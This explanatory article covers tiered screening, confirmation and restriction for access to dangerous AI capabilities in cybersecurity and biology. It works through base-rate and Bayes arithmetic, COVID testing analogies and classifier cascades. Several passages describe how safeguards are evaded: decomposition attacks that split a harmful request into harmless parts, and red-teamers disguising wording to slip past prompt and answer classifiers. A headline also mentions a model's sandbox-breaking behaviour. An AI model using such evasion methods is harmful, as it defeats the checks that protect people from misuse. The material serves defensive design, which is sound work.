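# Tiered screening and confirmation for access to dangerous AI capabilities

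## Screening, confirmation and restriction: the three parts of the scheme

Tiered screening and confirmation lets an AI company offer a dangerous capability to some people while keeping it from others. The company runs a fast automated check on everyone and a slower check on the few people who are flagged by the first or who apply for access, and it withholds the capability from those people until they pass. In 2026, companies use the method mostly for cybersecurity and biology, because in both fields the knowledge that helps a defender also helps an attacker.

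Suppose two people send an AI model the same message, which names a published flaw in a common web server and asks for a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in). One is a penetration tester, whom the server's owner has hired to attack it and report its weaknesses. The other plans to copy a clinic's patient records and sell them back to the clinic. If the provider answers both, the criminal gets his exploit, but if it refuses both, the tester has to go back to slower tools and the flaw may stay open for longer.

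Neither the tester nor the criminal would get the exploit from Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the general public on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers (automated systems that sort requests or answers into categories such as allowed and blocked) stop exploit generation and penetration testing, and that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The tester's firm can then apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. The criminal can also apply for Mythos, so the application check has to distinguish him from the tester using information that was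 not in his message.

A dual-use request can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, depending on who makes it and why. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Some safety systems try to infer the purpose from the conversation, but a criminal can falsely claim to be a penetration tester. Wybitul proposes getting the missing context from evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

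### What each part does, and what goes wrong without the others

Screening is a fast, cheap test applied to everyone, or to every request, to decide who needs a closer look. Its strength is coverage, but used alone it blocks people on suspicion, and many of them have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its conservatively tuned safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. By November the company was recording about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If both claims hold for the same mix of requests, roughly half of what Fable 5.1 blocked had not needed blocking. These are the company's own figures from early testing, so the exact share is uncertain.

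Confirmation is a slower, more accurate check, applied only to the cases that the screen or an application singles out. It gives the tester a way to show that the server's owner hired her. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models, describes human review as better suited to ambiguous cases but inherently slow and hard to scale. Some checks are faster, such as a commercial identity check, which Wybitul estimates costs under $2 per user, an amount a company could plausibly pay for millions of people. But a passport does not show whether its holder has permission to attack a particular server, and somebody has to read documents to establish that. Screening keeps the number of these reviews manageable. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries.

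Restriction is a limit on what a user can do, or on where a model can go, before, during or after a check. Without it, screening and confirmation only record the harm. For example, a classifier might flag a request for an exploit, and a reviewer might conclude two days later that the account belongs to a thief, who by then has already stolen patient records. The logs still help investigators, and may deter people who know that the company has their names.

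Restriction on its own fails in a different way, because it doesn't distinguish between users. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline days after their release (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026), so American defenders lost access too.

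A company that combines the three parts usually ends up with access tiers, which are levels of permitted use, each with its own entry requirements and limits. Passing a check moves a user up a tier but does not lift every limit. The company may also monitor users in higher tiers more closely, because the ordinary safeguards no longer block them.

### The disease-control comparison

Public health services have long combined screening, confirmation and restriction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a cheap antigen test gave a result in about fifteen minutes but was wrong in a fair number of cases. A laboratory PCR test was wrong less often but took a day or more, and in many countries people had to stay at home while they waited for the result. Similarly, when a farmer reports blisters that look like foot-and-mouth disease, veterinary authorities stop animals leaving the farm before the laboratory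 results arrive.

Several features also apply to AI access. Most people who take the test are harmless, the cheap test gives both false positives and false negatives, and the accurate test is too slow or too expensive to give to everybody. The restriction also starts on suspicion, because the damage can happen in the days spent waiting for a result.

Unlike most infected people, however, attackers try to defeat the test. An attacker whose request fails can reword it, open another account, or split it up. Wybitul describes the splitting as a decomposition attack, in which a question about how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection becomes a series of mundane questions, including the one about surface proteins. A system that would refuse the original question answers the smaller ones. An antigen test that catches 80% of infections this month will probably catch about 80% next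 month, unless the virus changes substantially. But a classifier that catches 80% of last month's attacks may catch fewer next month, because the people it caught now know what not to write.

Misuse also need not spread from user to user, and this weakens the case for a leaky screen more than it might seem. If each infected person infects two others on average, any measure that prevents more than half of those infections will shrink the outbreak, so a mediocre test, used widely, can end an epidemic. Misuse has no such threshold. Stop half of the people who want exploits and the other half do all the damage they were going to do, and if the capability is bad enough one of them may suffice. (Some things do spread: attackers share methods for getting past safeguards, and a stolen copy of a model can pass from hand to hand. There the logic of quarantine comes closer to fitting.)

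PCR detects the genetic material of the virus itself, but a confirmatory check on a user cannot detect intent directly. It relies on indirect evidence, such as a name, an employer or a contract with the owner of the target system. An infection also usually ends within a predictable time, so quarantine can have a fixed length. A vetted user may later change jobs, become malicious or lose a password to someone else, so restrictions on access may need to continue after the check.

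### What a provider can test

A provider can check three things: the person, the request, and conduct over time. Checks on the person include know-your-customer checks, in which a seller verifies who a customer is before serving them, and evidence of profession and authorisation. These are harder to fake than a chat message, but they reveal little about what the person will do on a given day. Checks on the request catch an exploit as the user asks for it or as the model writes it, but they run directly into the dual-use problem.

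A user's conduct over time can reveal misuse that is not apparent from a single request, such as a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task across several requests. The Frontier Model Forum lists logins from unexpected places and suspicious patterns of automated calls among the signs worth monitoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, adds that a company could restrict a user who often triggers its safety monitors. But a record of conduct takes time to build, and the company has to keep logs, which some customers will not accept. OpenAI may limit its more permissive cyber models for customers whose data it does not retain, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

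Any test a provider uses can err in two ways. A false positive is a legitimate case that the test flags, and a false negative is a malicious case that it misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for exploits and 10 of them are criminals. The base rate, the share of malicious cases in the population tested, is 1%. A screen flags 9 of the 10 criminals, so its sensitivity, the share of malicious cases that it flags, is 90%. It does not flag 891 of the 990 legitimate people, so its specificity, the share of legitimate cases that it leaves unflagged, is also 90%. The other 99 legitimate people are false positives. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged are therefore criminals, so the screen's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, is about 8%.

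Providers can easily count flags. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is such a count, and it doesn't measure the safeguards' sensitivity or specificity. Measuring those requires knowing which users were malicious, and attackers who went undetected don't appear in the statistics.

### Open and closed by default

An open default gives everyone access unless a test finds grounds for suspicion, while a closed default gives no one access until a test finds grounds for trust. When the test finds neither, a user who asks for an exploit gets it only under the open default.

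Most schemes combine open-by-default and closed-by-default access. Fable 5.2 is open by default for ordinary work but closed for much of cybersecurity and most biology research. Mythos 5.2 is closed to an organisation until its application succeeds. Wybitul recommends a similar mixture: most content stays freely available, and the system refuses grey-zone requests until the user completes verification.

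Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement if the provider demands it only for requests that it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal or verify and get an answer. The argument seems right about users. For safety, Wybitul states that verification must be strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This condition matters because an adversary can sometimes use a stolen credential to pass verification, but not to get around a flat refusal. Restricting material that was previously open is harder to justify, since it burdens every legitimate user of that material, and Wybitul leaves the tradeoff to be judged field by field. He thinks such restrictions are already justified in pathogen biology.

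### Why the scheme needs hosted access

All of this assumes hosted access, in which the model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor its use and end it. If the provider instead releases the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a provider can do after releasing a hosted model: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The provider can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Someone with a copy can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing.

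A developer could still check people before letting them download the weights, but only once, and anyone who passes can give the weights to someone who was never checked. Open weights have benefits, such as private use and independent auditing, and Toh and Jain would keep them for less capable systems.

### Content filters, staged releases and licences

A plain content filter checks only the text, so the tester and the criminal always get the same answer. The tiered scheme includes such a filter but also lets the answer depend on the user. The idea is older than the current programmes. *Structured access* (2022) distinguishes controls in an AI system from controls in the procedure for reaching it. For example, a developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet users instead of removing medical text from the training data.

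A staged release widens access over time, and the main decision is when to give the next group the model. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and called this a temporary step towards broader availability within weeks. An access tier, by contrast, can stay in place for as long as the capability is dangerous. In practice the two overlap, because the first group in a staged release has often been vetted.

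A licence is permission that an authority grants to a person or firm in advance, usually without seeing each later use. It can serve as evidence in a confirmatory check. Wybitul, for example, suggests asking for a government certificate to handle dangerous pathogens. But a licence alone does not screen the holder's later requests. Toh and Jain's proposal is closer to licensing than the company schemes are, because they want regulators to administer the tiers.

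### Which models companies hold back in late 2026

Anthropic opens its gated model, Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass its cybersecurity or life-sciences verification. The company describes it as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. On Anthropic's own benchmark of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. The gap is small enough to explain why the company takes precautions with other models too. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models, including Opus 5.5, also block most cyber work. Business customers outside the verification programme have narrower access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the fixes.

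Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first withheld it from the public, giving it instead to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). According to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google said capabilities at this level require a phased approach, and it planned to gather testers' feedback before a wide release. OpenAI has vetted defenders since February and gives those in its highest tiers more permissive models, beginning with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April.

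The shared reason is the one in the opening case, that a model good at finding a system's flaws for its owner is also good at finding them for a thief. In June, shortly before launching Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards both strong and precise enough to open such a model to everyone. It still released Fable 5, with safeguards that gave up some precision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* points out that there is also a commercial reason, since selective access lets the companies sell a capability they would otherwise have to withhold.

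## The arithmetic of two tests in sequence

A screen's flags become less reliable as the base rate of malicious accounts falls. Across all of a provider's accounts, that rate is probably far below 1%, and at that level most of the people flagged by even a very accurate screen are innocent. A second test can correct most of those mistakes. Multiplying the two tests' false positive rates gives the share of innocent people that both would flag, but only if the tests make their mistakes independently, which they often don't.

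Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who intend to misuse the model. The base rate is then 0.01%. (The numbers for accounts and applicants here are all invented.)

### Bayes' rule and the value of a flag

Pick an account at random. Write b for the probability that it is malicious, Se for the screen's sensitivity and Sp for its specificity. The probability that the account is malicious and the screen flags it is b × Se. The probability that it is legitimate and the screen flags it anyway is (1 − b) × (1 − Sp). Every flag arises in one of these two ways, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, is

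PPV = (b × Se) / (b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp))

This is Bayes' rule for a test with two outcomes. In general, the probability of A given B is P(A) × P(B given A) / P(B).

A screen with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 95 of the 100 malicious accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.9%, are correct, so the screen flags about 105 legitimate accounts for every malicious one it finds.

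*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) does nearly the same calculation for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has and a test that is 99% accurate. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then applies the rule to intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when activity on a computer system looks like an attack. His example is a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. If a detector catches every attack and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of attacks at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it catches every attack and the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alarms are real.

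Axelsson proved that if attacks are as rare as the two a day he assumed, the false alarm rate determines whether an alarm is good evidence of an attack, and the detection rate makes little difference. He also claimed that staff would soon ignore a detector with too many false alarms, but nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still found relatively high numbers of false positives and argued that researchers should study them as closely as true positives.

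The provider's screen behaves the same way. Perfect sensitivity would raise its predictive value from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting its false flags to a tenth, with no change in sensitivity, would raise it to nearly 9%.

### Adding the second test

Now the provider gives a slower check to the 10,094 flagged accounts, and blocks an account only if the check also finds against it. An attacker ends up blocked only if both tests catch him. Writing Se2 for the share of flagged attackers that the check catches:

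Overall sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

A legitimate user ends up blocked only if both tests are wrong about her. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2), so

Overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)

If the check has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it upholds the flag on about 86 of the 95 attackers and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate users, raising the predictive value from 0.9% to 46%. The overall specificity is 99.99%, well above that of either test alone, but the overall sensitivity falls to 85.5%, below that of either test.

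The formulas give the same result whichever test comes first. If the provider ran the slow check first, it would block the same accounts, but it would have to review 1,000,000 accounts instead of only the flagged ones. At half an hour each, that would take 500,000 hours instead of about 5,000. Even the smaller workload can be a strain. *Taqman PACMAN*, a study of a cheaper way to confirm positive rapid tests for COVID-19, describes how the volume of positives caused workflow problems in clinical laboratories.

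The five attackers whom the screen missed never reach the check, so they would keep their access even if the check were perfect. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, make this point about medicine, where a poor first test spoils the whole sequence however good the second is. The usual remedy is to put a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one second. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* recommends this arrangement for neglected tropical diseases and gives HIV testing as the best-known case. The order matters because the errors have different consequences. A false negative at the screen is final, while a false positive there leads to a review, which usually corrects it. If the check gives a false positive, somebody loses their access.

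A provider should loosen the screen only so far. Suppose it sets the screen to 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The screen then flags 99 attackers and 49,995 legitimate users, and about 89 attackers and 500 legitimate users remain flagged after confirmation. The provider catches three or four more attackers, but it has to do 40,000 more reviews and wrongly blocks 400 more people. If it tightens the screen to 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, it blocks only 10 legitimate users but catches only 63 attackers.

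The sensitivity of the confirmatory check matters too, because the sensitivity of the whole sequence is the product of the two tests' sensitivities. In the main example, the check clears nine or ten attackers, more than the screen does. Fanshawe and colleagues cite work from medical decision theory in which adding a test makes the whole sequence worse for some combinations of error rates and costs.

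The case for a loose screen also assumes that a flag does the user little harm before the review. If the provider blocks accounts as soon as the screen flags them, 9,999 legitimate users lose access while they wait. *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing* raised this objection in Germany, where everyone with a positive rapid test had to quarantine immediately. It considered a million rapid tests a week with 0.5% of people infected, and concluded that PCR would correct most of the false positives but at least several hundred people would still go into isolation unjustly.

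### When the tests share their mistakes

Independence means that a legitimate user flagged by the screen is no more likely than any other legitimate user to fail the check. This is hard to achieve. Suppose a classifier flags a security researcher because her prompts are full of exploit code, and a reviewer then reads only those prompts. The same exploit code gives him reason to suspect her. If reviewers uphold 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 legitimate users stay blocked instead of 100, and the predictive value falls from 46% to 4%.

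The overlap doesn't have to be large to do this. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the formula without the assumption of independence:

Overall specificity = 1 − ((1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + c)

Here c is the covariance, the extra probability, beyond chance, that both tests are wrong about the same legitimate user. In the example, both tests are wrong about 0.2% of legitimate users instead of the 0.01% expected by chance, so c is 0.19%. If the reviewers would clear 99% of legitimate users when shown all of them, the correlation is about 0.19, on a scale where 1 means that the tests always err together. This correlation, which most people would call weak, multiplies the wrongful blocks by twenty.

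Overlap on the malicious side, by contrast, is useful. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when results are positively dependent, the second test becomes more sensitive among the people the first one flagged. An attacker blatant enough to trigger the classifier is probably easy for a reviewer to recognise. The provider therefore wants two tests that both flag attackers but rarely both flag the same legitimate user. The practical way to get closer to this is to show the reviewer evidence the classifier never saw, such as the researcher's contract with the server's owner.

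Calculations often assume that the tests' errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* does so because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests' errors depend on one another. Sometimes the errors are almost completely dependent. Galipeau, Xavier and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous false positive results by SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen testing*, describe a woman who kept testing positive for COVID-19 on one brand of rapid test, although PCR and antibody tests ruled out an infection. Her doctors would have learned nothing from another test of the same brand. Tests can also miss the same infection repeatedly. Kunzmann, Lingjærde and colleagues (2021), in *The 'how' matters*, a simulation of testing in English schools, point out that the more similar a pupil's successive results are, the less a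 school gains by testing the pupil again.

### What happened with rapid tests and PCR

Covid testing provides real data on a scheme of this kind. Connor, Rogova and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Single vs Repeated Rapid SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Testing*, analysed 179,127 rapid tests that a New York-based company gave to employees without symptoms between November 2020 and October 2021. Of these, 623 were positive, and laboratory PCR tests confirmed 238 of the positives (38%) as infections.

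The company also offered a second rapid test within the hour to everyone with a positive result, and 569 people took it. PCR detected an infection in 207 of the 224 people (92%) who tested positive again, and in 17 of the 345 whose second test was negative. If the company had relied on the second rapid test instead of PCR, it would have sent those 17 infected people back to work.

These figures allow a rough check on whether the two tests' errors were independent. The first test gave a false positive about 0.2% of the time. Of the people who took both tests, 345 had a false positive on the first (the same number as above, by coincidence). An independent second test would have repeated the error for about one of them, but the actual second test repeated it for 17. The errors were heavily clustered, perhaps because the company used three brands of test and some were worse than others. Even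 so, the second test cleared 95% of these people. A correlated check can be well worth having, as long as nobody multiplies the error rates as though it were independent.

Rapid testing may also have worked across a whole country. Gabler, Raabe and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Strategies to Contain SARS-CoV-2*, simulated the epidemic in Germany, where new infections fell by almost 80% in May 2021. They compared it with a simulated spring without rapid tests, vaccinations or warmer weather, and attributed 41% of the difference in infections to rapid tests. More than half of that effect came from tests that people took for private reasons, often because they had symptoms or somebody at home had tested positive. The base rate among those people was higher, so their tests were more useful. However, the model assumes that PCR makes no errors, and much of the benefit comes from breaking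 chains of infection, which mostly don't exist in misuse.

Connor and colleagues could not say how many infections the rapid tests missed, because the laboratory checked only the positives. *Validation testing to determine the sensitivity of lateral flow testing* reports a study that also checked some of the negatives. Rapid tests on 7,185 university students produced two positives, and PCR confirmed both. The researchers also ran PCR on 718 randomly chosen negatives and found six infections, which implies that about 60 of the 62 infected students had received a negative result. The estimated sensitivity was 3.2%, with a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.6% to 15.6%. The missed students had less virus in their samples than the two whom the test caught, so they may have been less infectious. However carefully it was done, PCR on the positives alone could not have found them.

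In England the confirmatory test went wrong. In the autumn of 2021 people with a positive rapid test had to take a PCR test, and many trusted the PCR result over the rapid one. A laboratory in Wolverhampton was using the wrong threshold for a positive result, according to Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting*. Hounsome, Herr and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, estimate that the laboratory reported around 39,000 infected samples as negative in six weeks, and that each error led to about 1.5 further infections. Fetzer (2021), in *Measuring the Epidemiological Impact of a False Negative*, had estimated 0.6 to 1.6 further cases per error.

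The rapid test results could have revealed the problem at the laboratory. *Study‐design in pandemics* gives an example in which the national share of positive rapid tests that PCR contradicts rises from 8% to 12%. If the affected regions account for a tenth of those PCR tests, the share in those regions must have risen to nearly 50%, which is hard to overlook. An AI provider can similarly track the share of flags that each reviewer clears. If one reviewer's share jumps while the screen and the users stay the same, the provider should check that reviewer's work.

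### Two checks on applicants

Under a closed default an applicant has to pass both checks, so either of them can keep her out. Fanshawe and colleagues call this an OR rule, because one positive result is enough, and the rule for blocking flagged accounts an AND rule. With OR, the shares that each check lets through multiply for both groups:

Share of malicious applicants admitted = (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2)

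Share of legitimate applicants admitted = Sp1 × Sp2

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a more permissive model and 20 of them are malicious. The base rate is twenty times that of the ordinary accounts, since attackers have more reason than most users to apply. The first check passes 95% of legitimate applicants and 30% of malicious ones, and the second passes 95% and 20%. Six attackers pass the first check, and on average 1.2 pass both. Of the 9,980 legitimate applicants, about 9,007 get in and 973 do not. (This assumes that the people it refuses don't simply apply again.)

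When the provider blocks flagged accounts only after a second test confirms the flag, that test clears legitimate users but also some attackers. Requiring applicants to pass a second check before they get access has the opposite effect, because it stops more attackers but also turns away more legitimate people. A third check that also passed 95% of legitimate applicants would refuse another 450 of them.

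The figure of 1.2 attackers also depends on the two checks being independent. Suppose the first check examines a letter from an employer, and in the second a reviewer calls the phone number printed on the letter. An attacker who can forge the letter can also answer the phone, so all six attackers who pass the first check pass the second. Five times as many attackers then get in, and the provider may not realize that the second check adds no protection. A second check that relied on different evidence would work better even if it passed half of all attackers, because only three would get in.

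### What each error costs

Whether 46% is high enough to block an account depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that leaving one attacker active does R times as much harm as blocking one legitimate user. If an account is malicious with probability p, leaving it active costs p × R on average, and blocking it costs 1 − p. Blocking is the better choice when p × R is larger than 1 − p, which means when

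p > 1 / (1 + R)

If R is 10, the threshold is about 9%, so a flag upheld by an independent check (46%) justifies a block. A flag from the screen alone (0.9%) doesn't, and neither does one that reviewers upheld after reading the same prompts (4%).

If R is above roughly 1,040, the provider should skip confirmation and block everyone the screen flags, because confirmation frees 9,899 legitimate users and 9.5 attackers, or about 1,042 users per attacker. If R is above 9,999, the threshold falls below the base rate, so the provider should refuse even an account it knows nothing about, which is a closed default. This is a reason to treat capabilities differently, since R is probably modest if misuse could at worst deface some websites, but could run into the millions for help with a pandemic pathogen.

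The harm from a wrongful block also depends on what the block does. Sending one request to a weaker model is a small annoyance, but closing an account may lose someone a contract, so the provider needs much less evidence to reroute a request than to close an account.

Courts are at the other end of the scale. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, on forensic evidence, discusses the maxim attributed to Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, R is one-tenth and the threshold is 91%, which none of the flags above reaches. The paper also reports an objection from the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, that courts should keep the risk to each innocent person low as well as minimise the total harm from errors.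 A provider that accepts this objection would cap the share of legitimate users it blocks, even where a large R would justify blocking more.

### Choosing whom to check

A provider might hope to raise the base rate among the accounts it reviews by picking those that look risky in advance, such as new accounts or accounts from certain countries. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, worked out how much this helps in an idealised case where one offender hides among N people. Inspectors pick people at random, as at airport checkpoints, and keep no record of whom they have searched.

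If inspectors pick a given person with probability q each time, they need 1/q searches on average to reach that person. If p is the probability that this person is the offender, the expected number of searches needed to find the offender is the sum of p/q over everyone. Picking all N people equally often makes q equal to 1/N, so the sum is N. Picking people in proportion to suspicion makes q equal to p, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N. This kind of profiling is no better than random choice, because inspectors keep searching the same suspicious-looking innocent people. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would then face three times as many searches.

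For example, suppose one of 1,000 accounts belongs to an offender, and 100 of the accounts are each nine times as likely as any of the others to be the offender's. Finding that account takes an average of 1,000 searches under either uniform choice or proportional profiling, and 800 under the square-root rule.

The proof is sound, but it applies to inspectors who don't remember past searches, and an AI provider keeps records. Press also considers an inspector who can list everyone in order of suspicion and search each person once. In the example, that takes about 300 searches, far fewer than the square-root rule requires. The result is therefore an argument against repeatedly re-checking the same high-scoring users, not against risk scores as such. The result also assumes that the scores are accurate, which is hard to achieve according to Scientific American.

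Records help less when a single review can miss an attacker, as one in ten does in the main example, because someone has to recheck people who have already passed. Press shows that when reviews can miss attackers, the best plan for inspectors without records gives extra searches to people who are harder to recognise.

### If the base rate is wrong

Every figure for predictive value so far depends on there being 100 malicious accounts in a million, and no provider knows its true number. It could easily be ten times higher or lower. The same screen and checks would then give these results:

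| Malicious accounts per million | Accounts flagged by the screen | Correct flags | Correct after an independent check | Correct if the check upholds 20% of false flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,009 | 0.1% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10,094 | 0.9% | 46% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10,940 | 9% | 90% | 30% |

Several conclusions hold in every row. More than nine in ten of the screen's flags are wrong, so a flag justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to close an account. The provider needs capacity for 10,000 or 11,000 reviews. It wrongly blocks about 100 people if the check is independent and about 2,000 if reviewers repeat the screen's mistakes. Among applicants, the forged letter still lets in five times as many attackers, whether 2 or 200 of them apply.

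The objection does hold against any claim about how likely a particular blocked user is to be guilty, because an 8% chance of guilt is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban than a 90% chance. If R is 10, the threshold is 9%, and only 10 accounts in a million are malicious, the provider should not block a user even after an independent check. The cost ratio that justifies a closed default also changes, from about 10,000 to about 1,000 or 100,000.

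Counting flags can't reliably distinguish 10 malicious accounts from 100. The 90 extra accounts would add 85 flags to about 10,000, while a drop in the screen's specificity from 99% to 98.99% would add 100. Randomly auditing unflagged accounts, as was done to find the missed infections among the students, wouldn't work any better. Nearly 1% of those students were infected, so 718 PCR tests were enough to find six cases. Here five attackers remain among 989,906 unflagged accounts, and reviewers would have to examine about 200,000 accounts to find one. If their reviews had 99% specificity, they would also wrongly accuse about 2,000 people.

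## Automated screening of requests and accounts

An AI company usually screens traffic with two classifiers. The first uses little compute and checks everything, and the second uses more and checks only what the first has flagged. Engineers call this a cascade. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, in which the first layer used little compute to reject the vast majority of negative examples and left the ambiguous ones for layers that used more.

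### One request through the system

Suppose the penetration tester who wants an exploit for a published web server flaw sends her request to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers first check whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, without trying to judge whether the request is harmful. A flag from any one classifier sends the request to the second tier. Hers is clearly about cybersecurity, so it goes there.

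The second tier is a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety policy. It identifies which threat category, if any, the answer belongs to, and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. For people outside OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, the system also restricts some dual-use work, such as large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and exploits that chain several flaws together. A question about configuring a firewall would also reach the second tier, but the model should allow the answer.

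For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If this check finds signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or blocks it.

Astra may also refuse requests without the classifiers, because OpenAI trained it to. For biology, OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

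OpenAI may follow a block with a deeper automated review if the account reaches a certain level of risk. In some cases, a person also reviews the account.

### What each check can see

A classifier that sees only the prompt can miss a request whose parts are harmless until the model combines them, and one that sees only the answer can miss harmful content in disguised wording. Anthropic's earlier system used one of each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past both. Some of the disguised answers made no sense to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

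Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. This makes it harder for attackers to find a disguise that works, because the wording has to hide the meaning from the classifier but still be clear enough for the model to follow.

Disguising a request to get it past the classifier may also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. When they disguised the questions with one of the attacks, it got 49%, and with another it got 32.3%. The second attack lowered accuracy far more than the first, so attackers may well find others that lower it less.

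Checking a model's activations takes less computation than checking the text. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes can also detect problems when the text looks harmless, but that developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of a model.

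Training a probe to work in the middle of an answer is awkward, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared paragraph, although nothing is wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the probe's errors. If z is the probe's score at some point in the text, the weight of an error there is proportional to

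exp(z / τ)

where τ is a constant that they set to 1. Low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which teaches the probe to avoid confident false alarms. They also average the scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. It would therefore be a poor choice for blocking people without a second check.

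### Why a cascade costs less

Let c1 be the cost of running the cheap check on one exchange, c2 the cost of the better one, and e the share of traffic that the first check escalates to the second. The average cost per exchange is

c1 + e × c2

and the cascade is cheaper than running the better check on everything as long as c1 is less than (1 − e) × c2.

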